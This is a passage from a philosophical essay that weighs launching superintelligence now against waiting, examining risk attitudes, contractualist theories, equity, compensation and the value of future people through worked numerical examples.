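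Concern for relatives can change whether a person should prefer to launch now or wait. For a woman of 60 with a 15% chance of dying within ten years, launching now raises her chance of reaching the cures by about 7 percentage points but lowers her grandson's by nearly 8, so if she values his life as much as her own, she should prefer to wait. Her neighbour, a healthy man of 35, would prefer to wait for his own sake and his small daughter's. But if he cares just as much about his 70-year-old mother, he should prefer to launch now, because her gain of 21 points is larger than his and his daughter's combined loss.

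The wish for the world not to end does not cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone wants the opposite. Bostrom agrees that his model omits this wish, and says it belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk. The omission is serious because, as another commenter pointed out, earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. If several had done so, we would probably not be here.

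Others doubt that extra centuries are worth having. Bostrom discusses the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so further years add little. He replies that long lives seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the cures are supposed to end. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want to live to 900.

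Ordinary medicine may also improve during the wait. If it halved death rates for the next ten years, the expected deaths from waiting would fall from 768 million to about 464 million, and the age above which people gain from launching now would rise by nearly a decade. Bostrom accepts that medical progress could justify waiting. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. But he doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence will cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. The same delays might slow the cures that follow a launch, but in his models death rates fall immediately. A specialised medical AI might also provide some of the benefits without the main risk. The more likely that is, the weaker the case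 for an early launch.

Häggström also objected that the calculation leaves out consent. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar complaint that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful whoever decides about AI. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails because one decision about AI applies to everyone, and in the running example about three-quarters of people should wait while the rest should go ahead today.

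## Choose how cautious to be on other people's behalf

All these calculations value a 50% chance of 80 more years the same as a guaranteed 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and that some would refuse it even with $10,000 added.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the same prospect. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) describes a patient who must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten her life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so someone who goes by averages will take it. But a patient who prefers the certain loss doesn't seem to be making a mistake, and a growing number of decision theorists think that both choices are rational. If they are right, whoever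 decides for 8 billion people whether to launch has to choose an attitude to risk as well as estimate the years and the probabilities.

### Two ways to model caution

Bostrom models caution by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. In his formula, L years of life are worth L to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. He uses a γ of 0.26, taken from research in health economics. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls from about 33% to about 26%.

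The philosopher Lara Buchak starts from the thought that someone might value every year equally and still care more about what happens if things go badly. Under her rule, called risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the best outcome and r(p) is the weight the person gives to it. If r(p) is simply p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use p², so that a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 50% chance as only 25%. For her, a launch with risk x is better than no launch when

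(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40

The chance of success must therefore be above √(40/1,400), or about 17%, so the risk must be below about 83%. If a successful launch gives people 60 years instead of 1,400, the chance of success must be above √(40/60), or about 82%, so the risk must be below about 18%.

Bostrom's formula gives the same two limits if γ is 0.5, so these gambles can't show which model describes a person better, but others can. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) explains that people who maximise expected value can't have both preferences, whatever value they place on each sum, but people who follow Buchak's rule can.

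In either model, a 10% risk is far below the limit if success brings 1,400 years. To refuse it, someone using Buchak's rule would have to raise the chance of success to about the 34th power, and would then give almost no weight to a 50% chance of any gain. Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. This corresponds to a power of about 2.6, which gives limits of 75% and just under 15%.

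Caution matters more if the cures are modest. For a healthy child who has 75 years left and would gain 20 more from a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is 21% based on average years of life. Squaring the chance of success lowers that limit to 11%. The most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable lowers it to about 9%, which makes the 10% risk too high.

This kind of caution can't fully explain why, as Häggström guesses, an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of death for the prospect of living to 1,000. Such a person probably also doubts the value of the extra centuries or cares about more than their own lifespan.

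Both models assume people know the probabilities. Many people also prefer known odds to unknown ones, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson, 2019) describes this attitude as seemingly reasonable. Death rates from ordinary causes are well known and the risk from superintelligence is not, so anyone with this attitude has an extra reason to prefer waiting.

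### Buchak's principle

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice. She would make an exception if you knew he would take the risk, or if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

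She concludes that we should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". "Within reason" excludes attitudes like that of someone who never leaves the house for fear of an accident.

Buchak argues that if you are buying ice cream for someone, the fact that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. But if most people would accept a dangerous gamble and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks the majority's view doesn't entitle you to impose it on a stranger. She explains that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification. If you treat an acquaintance's moderate pain with heat and leave him in agony, the chance that he had a spasm, which heat would have helped, is a poor excuse, but if you use ice and his pain stays the same, the chance that heat would have made it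 much worse is a good one.

Thoma objects that Buchak hasn't justified letting people complain about boldness but not about excessive caution. The point about excuses helps answer this, but it probably won't persuade someone who already thinks missed benefits matter as much as harms. A man who dies in the ninth year of the wait could fairly complain that the developer was too cautious.

Caution can also be the wrong policy for people who are already in a bad position. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that a bold choice for someone else is easier to justify when all the options are bad. The man of 90 is in this position, but even the most cautious attitude that Buchak's principle allows favours an immediate launch on his behalf, because he is so unlikely to survive the wait.

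In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew accepts part of Buchak's principle. He describes eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without time to consult them, whether to try a dangerous section. If she falls, they all fall. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. But he doesn't give the most cautious person a veto. He thinks you could take a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. He proposes averaging the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, with extra weight for the cautious, whenever the choice might harm them.

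This version is more plausible for a decision that affects 8 billion people, because a rule of always deferring to the most cautious reasonable person would forbid a great deal. The extra weight is hard to choose, though, and Pettigrew leaves it open.

It is also unclear why a decider should copy people's attitudes to risk at all. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the lettuce on the left when two are equally good. Someone shopping for him needn't respect that habit. An attitude to risk might be a similar habit if it is only a way of pursuing other goals, and a cautious person might be glad to have a bolder agent. But overriding people's caution looks much more like disrespect if they value safety for its own sake or if caution is an important part of their character. The comparison with lettuces is also unconvincing when the risk is a one-in-ten chance of death.

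In practice, people don't follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. They are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less.

### Caution about each person or about the total

Buchak's principle applies to decisions for one person. A decider can extend it to a whole population in two ways. She can work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's caution, and then add up the results. Or she can add up the lives first and then be cautious about the total.

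The order makes a large difference in the running example. Someone who cares only about reaching the cures will prefer whichever launch gives her the better chance, and squaring both chances doesn't change which is larger. So however cautious people are, the age at which they start to gain from launching now is still their early fifties.

A decider who is cautious about the total favors waiting by a much wider margin. Launching now gives a 90% chance that 8 billion people survive, which the decider counts as 81%, so launching is worth 6.48 billion lives. Waiting gives a 98% chance that 7.38 billion survive, which the decider counts as 96%, so waiting is worth about 7.09 billion. Waiting is therefore better by about 610 million lives, compared with 32 million on plain averages. With a 1% background risk of another catastrophe, launching now is better on plain averages, but the cautious decider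 still favors waiting by about 470 million.

The two methods differ because no individual knows whether she will die of ordinary causes during the wait, but the decider knows that about 620 million people will.

The decider can therefore go against what everyone wants. Suppose everyone had the same 7.75% chance of dying during the ten years, and launching now carried a 9% risk. Each person would have a 91% chance of reaching the cures if the developer launched now and a 90.4% chance if it waited, so everyone who cared only about reaching them would want an immediate launch. A decider who squared the chances and applied them to the total would still wait. She might have a good reason to be especially afraid of extinction, but she couldn't describe waiting as caution on those people's behalf.

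The philosopher Simon Blessenohl found a more general conflict. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it as sometimes having to choose either an option that everyone dislikes or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. Mogensen gives an example with two people who both square the probability of a gain when valuing a gamble, so a one-in-two chance counts as a quarter. They can have 5 units of welfare each, or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Each values the flip at a quarter of 11, or 2.75, and so prefers the certain 5, even though the flip is sure to produce a total of 11 instead of 10.

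Mogensen adapts a second case from the philosopher Jacob Nebel to address the objection that the flip is worse because its result is so unequal. In this case, two lotteries always produce the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Both people prefer the same lottery, although someone who cares only about how good the outcome is has no reason to choose it. If the other lottery paid each person a few dollars more, its outcome would certainly be better, but both would still reject it.

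There is also no easy way to construct a collective attitude to risk. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (2020), Hayashi considers two natural requirements, that society should become more cautious when its members do and that it should prefer whatever they all prefer. He shows that, once everyone's ranking of outcomes that involve no risk is fixed, society can meet both only by copying one individual's attitude to risk.

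These conflicts mostly don't arise in the choice between launching now and never launching, because everyone would die together or gain together. They matter more during the ten-year wait, when some people gain while others lose.

### When caution counts against survival

In his main argument, Pettigrew considers a donor who wants to produce as much happiness as possible, including for people who don't exist yet. He gives humanity a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving for a billion years in great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving that long in misery, which he assumes is exactly as bad as the happiness is good. If the donor weights each outcome by its probability and takes the average, they should help prevent extinction.

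The answer changes if she is moderately cautious and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5. The weight of the happy future then falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. A long future looks like a bad gamble, so she should give her money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and is agnostic about what to conclude.

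I would first question the assumption that the happy future is so unlikely. If it had a 50% chance and the miserable one 0.5%, the ratio between them would be the same. But even a donor who squared the probabilities would give the happy future a weight of 25% and the miserable one about 1%, and would want humanity to survive. Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the chance of near-term extinction. With a power of 1.5, however, the result fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable.

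Mogensen objects to Pettigrew's use of other people's attitudes to risk. We should respect those attitudes because we should be able to justify our choices to each person, but Pettigrew applies an averaged attitude to total happiness, which can mean doing what everyone affected would reject. It is also hard to respect the attitudes of people who might never exist. Mogensen argues that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, so we can't calculate how good a gamble is for her if she might never be born as a result. A defender of extinction therefore can't claim to be deferring to the caution of future people, though this doesn't show that a long future is worth the risk of misery.

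A developer couldn't use Pettigrew's argument to make its 10% risk look harmless either, because if a long future is a bad gamble, a successful launch that leads to one is much less appealing.

### What a bold decider may do

People who start AI companies are probably bolder than average, and they are entitled to take risks with their own lives and money. They may volunteer for the first untested treatments against ageing, or try to persuade the rest of us that we are too timid. They may also take risks on other people's behalf when the worst result is only a smaller benefit. In Pettigrew's example, you may choose a holiday for yourself and a more cautious companion in Bucharest, which could be merely good or wonderful, over one in Budapest that is sure to be very good. Similarly, a developer could fund an ambitious medical project that might fail, as long as failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

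Developers shouldn't assume that everyone else is as bold as they are, particularly when they could ask. They also shouldn't let their boldness influence their estimate of the risk. A developer that believes the risk is 10% but reports 5%, because it thinks the gamble is worth taking, prevents more cautious people from judging the gamble for themselves.

A greater tolerance for risk also can't justify launching now on behalf of the healthy child. Waiting gives her a better chance of reaching the cures, and almost certainly ten more years of life first. If length of life is what matters, even a reckless person in her position would wait, so a developer that launches now can't tell her parents that it is just more willing to take risks than they are.

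## Check whether risks and benefits are fairly shared

A developer that launches now cannot tell the healthy child that the gamble is good for her, but it might tell her that other people need an early launch much more than she needs a later one. Contractualists take this kind of reply seriously because they compare individuals' objections to each option, one person at a time. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of contractualism, thinks it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

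*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses Scanlon's case of Jones, a worker receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. They should do so even if this upsets millions of viewers, because no single viewer's loss is nearly as bad as Jones's pain.

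This theory seems promising for people who object to being killed, but contractualists disagree about how to count an objection to a harm that may never happen, such as death from the launch.

### Frick's vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick devised the standard test case. Rüger (2018) sets it out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* to criticise Frick's view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die, and nobody can know which. Vaccine 3 also saves 999,000 children unharmed, but is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

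Ex ante contractualists, such as Frick and Aaron James, compare people's prospects. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 points to Ann, one of the children, and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 points for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and so would every other child's guardian. Frick therefore chooses it too. He rejects Vaccine 3 because each of the 1,000 identified children could object to certain death.

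Ex post contractualists, such as Sophia Reibetanz and Rüger, compare outcomes. Vaccine 2 is practically certain to leave some child dead, and that child can object to death itself, not just to a 0.1% chance of it. A paralysed leg is a much smaller burden, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1.

Most people probably agree with Frick about the vaccines, but the ex ante version does worse in another case. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes the case, which comes from Reibetanz. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one landmine. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, and the explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so each one's expected burden is a tenth of yours. The ex ante version therefore permits you to leave the mine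 there, although one of the labourers is sure to be badly hurt.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante version makes too much depend on what the decider knows. If the doctors lost the genetic records, Vaccine 3 would give every child the same prospects as Vaccine 2 and would become permissible, though the same 1,000 children would die. He also imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must let him either kill the hostage behind the ordinary glass or fire at the other 25, whose boxes would crack and disfigure them, leaving each at 9.5 on a ten-point scale. If you can see who is behind the ordinary glass, every contractualist would say to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so the ex ante version requires you to let him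 kill.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante version because it could justify rules that help nearly everyone by sacrificing a few people chosen at random. A rule that drafted a tiny minority by lot for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everybody's prospects, because most people would get better medicine and never be drafted. Frick replies with a "decomposition test", under which a plan that unfolds in stages is acceptable only if each voluntary act in it can be justified to each person at the time. The medical draft fails this test because researchers who force an unwilling woman into an experiment can no longer justify it to her as being in her interest.

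Frick's test deals well with the experiments and with the lottery that had the same average life expectancy as Bostrom's gamble, since somebody would have to kill the people who drew the losing tickets. But it gives no protection against the launch, because once the developer has started the machine, there is no further human act for the victims to veto. It would be odd if handing the last stage to a machine made the plan easier to justify.

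### The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old

In the running example, a 20-year-old woman has a 1% risk of dying within ten years and an 80-year-old man has a 60% risk. If the developer launches now, each has a 90% chance of reaching the cures. If it waits, her chance rises to 97% and his falls to 39%. Launching now therefore lowers her chance by 7 percentage points, while waiting lowers his by 51. Because his loss would be larger, an ex ante contractualist who compares only prospects favors launching now. About three-quarters of humanity would lose from an early launch, but this does not change the conclusion, because contractualists do not add one person's complaint to another's.

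Under the theory, launching now would still be preferable even if the chance of killing everyone were much higher, at 40%. The healthy child would lose 38 points, and the man of 90 would still gain 55. Expected deaths would be 3.2 billion, compared with 768 million from waiting.

Frick discusses a smaller version of this problem. A mining company can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save twenty, and Frick admits that his theory then "goes too far". He would supplement it with a concern for the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much on its own if it needs a supplement whenever it gives the wrong answer. In the running example, the supplement would surely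 forbid a launch at a 40% risk, but at 10% it would bring back a comparison of totals that is too close to rely on.

Rüger's point about information also applies to the launch. Suppose somebody erased every record and sign of people's age and health. As far as anyone could tell, each person would have a 90% chance of reaching the cures if the developer launched now and a 90.4% chance if it waited. The ex ante version's verdict would change from launching to waiting, even though nobody's fate had changed.

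A contractualist can avoid favouring the launch by giving more weight to the claim not to be killed than to the claim to be saved. The 20-year-old is asking the developer not to kill her, and the 80-year-old is asking it to rescue him. To prevail, her claim would have to count about seven times as much as his, point for point. To protect the healthy child against the man of 90, the ratio would have to be about eleven. Anyone who would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that could save eleven others already accepts something similar. But these ratios are far above the 7% premium on killing that was enough to favour waiting when we counted deaths. That premium was enough because we added up the small losses that an early launch imposes on many people, whereas here we consider each person's claim separately.

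Comparing outcomes does not protect the young better, even though an objection to death no longer shrinks with its probability. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post version against the charge that it would ban air travel and much else, partly by limiting its scope. A harm counts in full only if it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it; otherwise, an ex post contractualist may discount it. If the developer waits, somebody will certainly die in the meantime, but if it launches now, there is a 90% chance that nobody will. The strongest complaint is therefore against waiting. More generally, under this theory, a project that is sure to kill one stranger can be more objectionable than one with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

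If the ex post contractualist refuses to discount the 10%, people face death on either side, and Endörfer would break the tie by comparing how many would die. For example, ambulances may ignore traffic rules if they save more people than they run over. The comparison is then again between 800 million expected deaths and 768 million, which narrowly favors waiting.

### Two middle positions and a charge against both sides

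Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante version while answering the objection about missing information. He uses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. The first would make a Florida man lose his leg. The second would release dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic weakness. Nobody knows who that person is, but the dust would be certain to kill them, so Steuwer counts their objection in full and chooses the loss of the leg. If a truly random roulette wheel in the sky picked the victim instead, no Californian's death would be certain in advance. Each could object only to a 1 in 40 million risk of death, and Steuwer would allow the wheel.

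Steuwer's view gives opponents of an early launch little help. The machine's design may already settle whether it will kill everyone, but nobody knows that it will, so we can't describe anyone as certain to die from the launch. Some people, however, are certain to die if the launch is delayed. Somewhere an apparently healthy woman of 20 has an undetected disease that will kill her within ten years. Steuwer would count her complaint against waiting in full, even though nobody knows she has the disease.

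Suikkanen starts from the ex post version and adds that people can also complain about the risks they have lived under. A victim of Russian roulette can object to the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and also to his death if it does. This explains rather well what people could complain about if they learned, years after a safe launch, how much risk the developer had imposed on them. But it doesn't settle the choice in their favour, because an 80-year-old who dies during the wait can object to his death and to a risk of about 61%, while a 20-year-old killed by the launch can object to her death and to a risk of 10%.

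In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the law professor Barbara Fried argues that contractualism cannot avoid adding up gains and losses across people. If people judge principles by what will actually happen to them, someone can reject nearly every useful activity, because nearly all such activities eventually kill somebody. If they judge by their prospects, then under ordinary assumptions each person will prefer whatever produces the best total, and the theory ends up relying on the aggregation it was meant to replace.

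One of those assumptions is that good and bad prospects are spread evenly, and Fried notes that there are exceptions. The launch is one, because those who gain and those who lose differ in age. The ex ante version favours launching now, while the count of deaths slightly favours waiting, so the ex ante version does not reduce to adding up in this case. Given the 40% case, some readers may prefer adding up.

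### An equal chance of dying together

A launch that risks extinction gives everyone now alive the same 10% chance of being killed, including the developer's staff. People often object that an imposed risk falls on only a few, such as those who live beside a factory, but that objection doesn't apply here. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes equality in the risks people run from equality in who dies. The risk of extinction is equal in both senses, because nobody would be spared if it happened.

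Waiting is far less equal than launching, because the man of 90 has a 95% chance of dying before the launch and the healthy child has a 0.3% chance. Someone who cared only about equal chances of survival would launch at once. Equality is therefore a weak objection to the launch and can even be a reason for it.

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved more generally, in *Equity and Public Risk*, that a planner who prefers equal risks and judges results by the number of deaths has to be willing to gamble with that number. We can see why with two people, Ann and Bob, and four arrangements that each cause one death on average.

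| | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is sure to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A separate coin flip for each | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One flip kills both or neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One flip decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose that the planner prefers separate coin flips to Ann's certain death, because the flips are fairer. If v(n) is the value she gives to n deaths, then

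¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) > v(1)

Subtracting ½v(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½v(0) + ½v(2) > v(1)

So she must also prefer an even chance of losing both people to the certain loss of one. If she applies the same reasoning to the whole world, she must prefer a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die to the certain death of 800 million. Her preference for equal risks therefore leads her to prefer rarer, larger disasters.

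Keeney's proof doesn't show that everyone who cares about fairness must welcome such gambles. His planner sees no difference between the first and last rows of the table, because exactly one person dies in each. Most of us do see a difference, because Ann and Bob have the same chance of survival in the last row. A planner who cares directly about people's chances, and not only about the death toll, can choose the last row and avoid any risk that both die.

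The proof also assumes that the risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) consider two people, one with a 1/2 risk of death and the other with a 1/4 risk. If these risks are independent, the chance that both die is 1/8. If a planner evens out the risks at 3/8 each, that chance can be anything from zero to 3/8, depending on how the two risks are linked. In an extinction everyone dies together, so their risks of dying from it are as closely linked as possible.

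Often nobody knows how the risks are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner who can fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake, in which case she knows that exactly one will fall. If she instead spreads the protection so that each building has a two-in-three chance of standing, one still falls on average, but she no longer knows how likely all three are to fall together. Dividing the world's work among several AI systems built by the same method might create a similar problem, because it would be hard to tell whether they would fail separately or at once.

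Most people don't seem to share the preference for gambling that Keeney derived. A 1982 follow-up, also called *Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group with independent risks that cause one death on average. The results suggest that a majority would rather avoid the chance of a larger disaster.

### Priority for the worse off

Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the gamble and are less able to wait for better odds. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average years remaining but doesn't close it.

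In the running example, launching now rather than waiting saves, on average, 558 million of the 620 million people who would otherwise die during the ten years, but leads to 590 million more deaths among everyone else. If the first group's lives are given only 6% more weight, launching now is the better choice.

The old have fewer years left but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on how we measure it. Bostrom thinks years already lived are irrelevant. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds it more plausible to give priority to people whose whole lives will be short. He rejects the idea that a life is full at about seventy, but accepts that it would favour the young and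 a much longer wait.

His preferred measure, which gives priority to people with short lives, may support waiting more than he suggests. He applies it to the lives people can expect without superintelligence. Most children in rich countries are well off by that standard, so the measure favours speed. But if we look at how people fare in each possible outcome and give priority to the worst cases, it favours caution, because the shortest lives are those of children killed by a failed launch. Such a launch would kill all of the roughly two billion people under 15, while most deaths during the wait would come much later in life.

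The argument about the poor has a different weakness. It assumes the cures will reach them. A farmer who will never be able to afford the cures gets only risk from the launch. Launching now exposes him to a 10% chance of being killed, compared with at most 2% if the developer waits.

### A share for everyone exposed

Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves these questions out of his calculation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider them in an earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They point out that if machines replace most human labour, income will shift from workers to owners. Automated surveillance could also let a regime keep a larger share, because it would no longer need much public support.

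They describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. They derive from this a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm. They warn against applying it too strictly, because innovators who had to pay for every risk they imposed, but collected nothing for the wider benefits of their work, might innovate too little.

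Sharing the gains from superintelligence could cost little. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, going from giving away nothing to giving away 0.1% could matter more than going from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and his colleagues add that nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence, so even likely winners have reason to agree now to share, as insurance. A developer has less of this reason to agree as its lead grows.

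Endörfer's work helps to show whether contractualists can demand such an arrangement. He uses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Society can ban air travel, allow it without compensating victims, or allow it and compensate them. Even if Jeb can't reasonably insist on a ban, he can reject air travel without compensation, because compensation is better for him and costs others little. The girl in Azerbaijan can make the same objection to a launch whose owners keep everything.

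It is harder to say what kind of compensation she can demand. Suppose ten million people live under the flight paths, each has a one-in-a-million chance of an injury like Jeb's, and $500,000 would make up for it. The airlines could pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and the victims nothing more. The two schemes are worth the same to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on the first. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to remind Jeb of his 50 cents, and concludes that only ex post contractualism explains what Jeb is owed.

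For extinction, the better kind of compensation isn't available. A share in the gains, unlike insurance, pays out only if the disaster doesn't happen. An ex ante contractualist can still count it, since it improves the girl's prospects. For an ex post contractualist, it doesn't answer the complaint of those who would die. A developer could still owe full compensation to people who survive a successful launch but lose their livelihoods because of it.

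Sharing the benefits is also a better reason to launch eventually than to launch today. If the girl would get the same share after a safer launch in ten years, the promise of a share gives her no reason to accept the extra risk now. If she is as healthy as the child in the example, her life after an early launch would have to be about 9% better than after a late one to make up for that risk. The developer could offer the young a larger share, paid for by the old, who gain the most from speed. But in a world where everyone is already rich, more money probably could not make a life 9% better.

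Some risks are unacceptable even with generous compensation. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, provided they pay in full for any injury. The rule is wrong because it lets people do what they like to others as long as they pay. A developer that offered everyone a share of the profits and then launched without asking them would face the same objection.

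People must also be able to enforce the promise. A court or a government might be able to hold the developer to it before the launch, but afterwards the owners of a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to make them pay. If the girl thinks they have only an even chance of keeping their word, the share is worth about half as much to her, while her risk of being killed stays the same.

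## Decide how much the good of future people counts

A developer can promise a share of the gains only to people who exist. But most of those who would benefit from a successful launch have not been born, and never will be if it fails. On an impersonal view, which counts those lives too, the people now alive are a small minority of those at stake, and the narrow gap between 800 million and 768 million expected deaths no longer matters much.

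### A very long future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument that seems to favour hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at a time. Each century of delay in settling it therefore prevents roughly that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second. The ten-year wait in the running example would prevent about 10<sup>22</sup>.

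Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-year delay wastes almost none of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. By his reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The developer reduces the risk by 8 points by waiting ten years, and that reduction would be worth a delay of more than 80 million. On this reckoning, the developer should wait even if a decade of research reduced the risk by only one in 100 million.

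The best wait was often much shorter in Bostrom's later models because they leave out future people. He had already pointed out in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe, while someone who wants the largest total of good lives should always choose safety.

In the running example, if research removes about 15% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about five years when we count only people alive today. If we also count a billion years of future lives, the best wait is about a century, provided nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. With a 1% chance of some other catastrophe in each decade, the best wait falls to about 17 years, because after that, waiting another year adds more risk from other catastrophes than research removes.

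We can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that humanity will settle other galaxies. With that background risk, launching now led to about 40 million fewer expected deaths among people alive today. But waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 97%. If a future life that never happens counts as much as a death today, 570 million future lives, or about four years of births at the current rate, are enough to make waiting the better choice.

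### Survival and quality

These sums treat every future in which humanity survives as equally good. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) instead multiplies the chance of survival by the average value of the futures that would follow. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve has a value of 1. A near-best future, which he and Moorhouse also call a eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9.

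Suppose that an early launch would lead to futures worth 0.5 on average and a later one to futures worth 0.4.

| | Chance of survival | Average value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| Wait ten years | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.392 |

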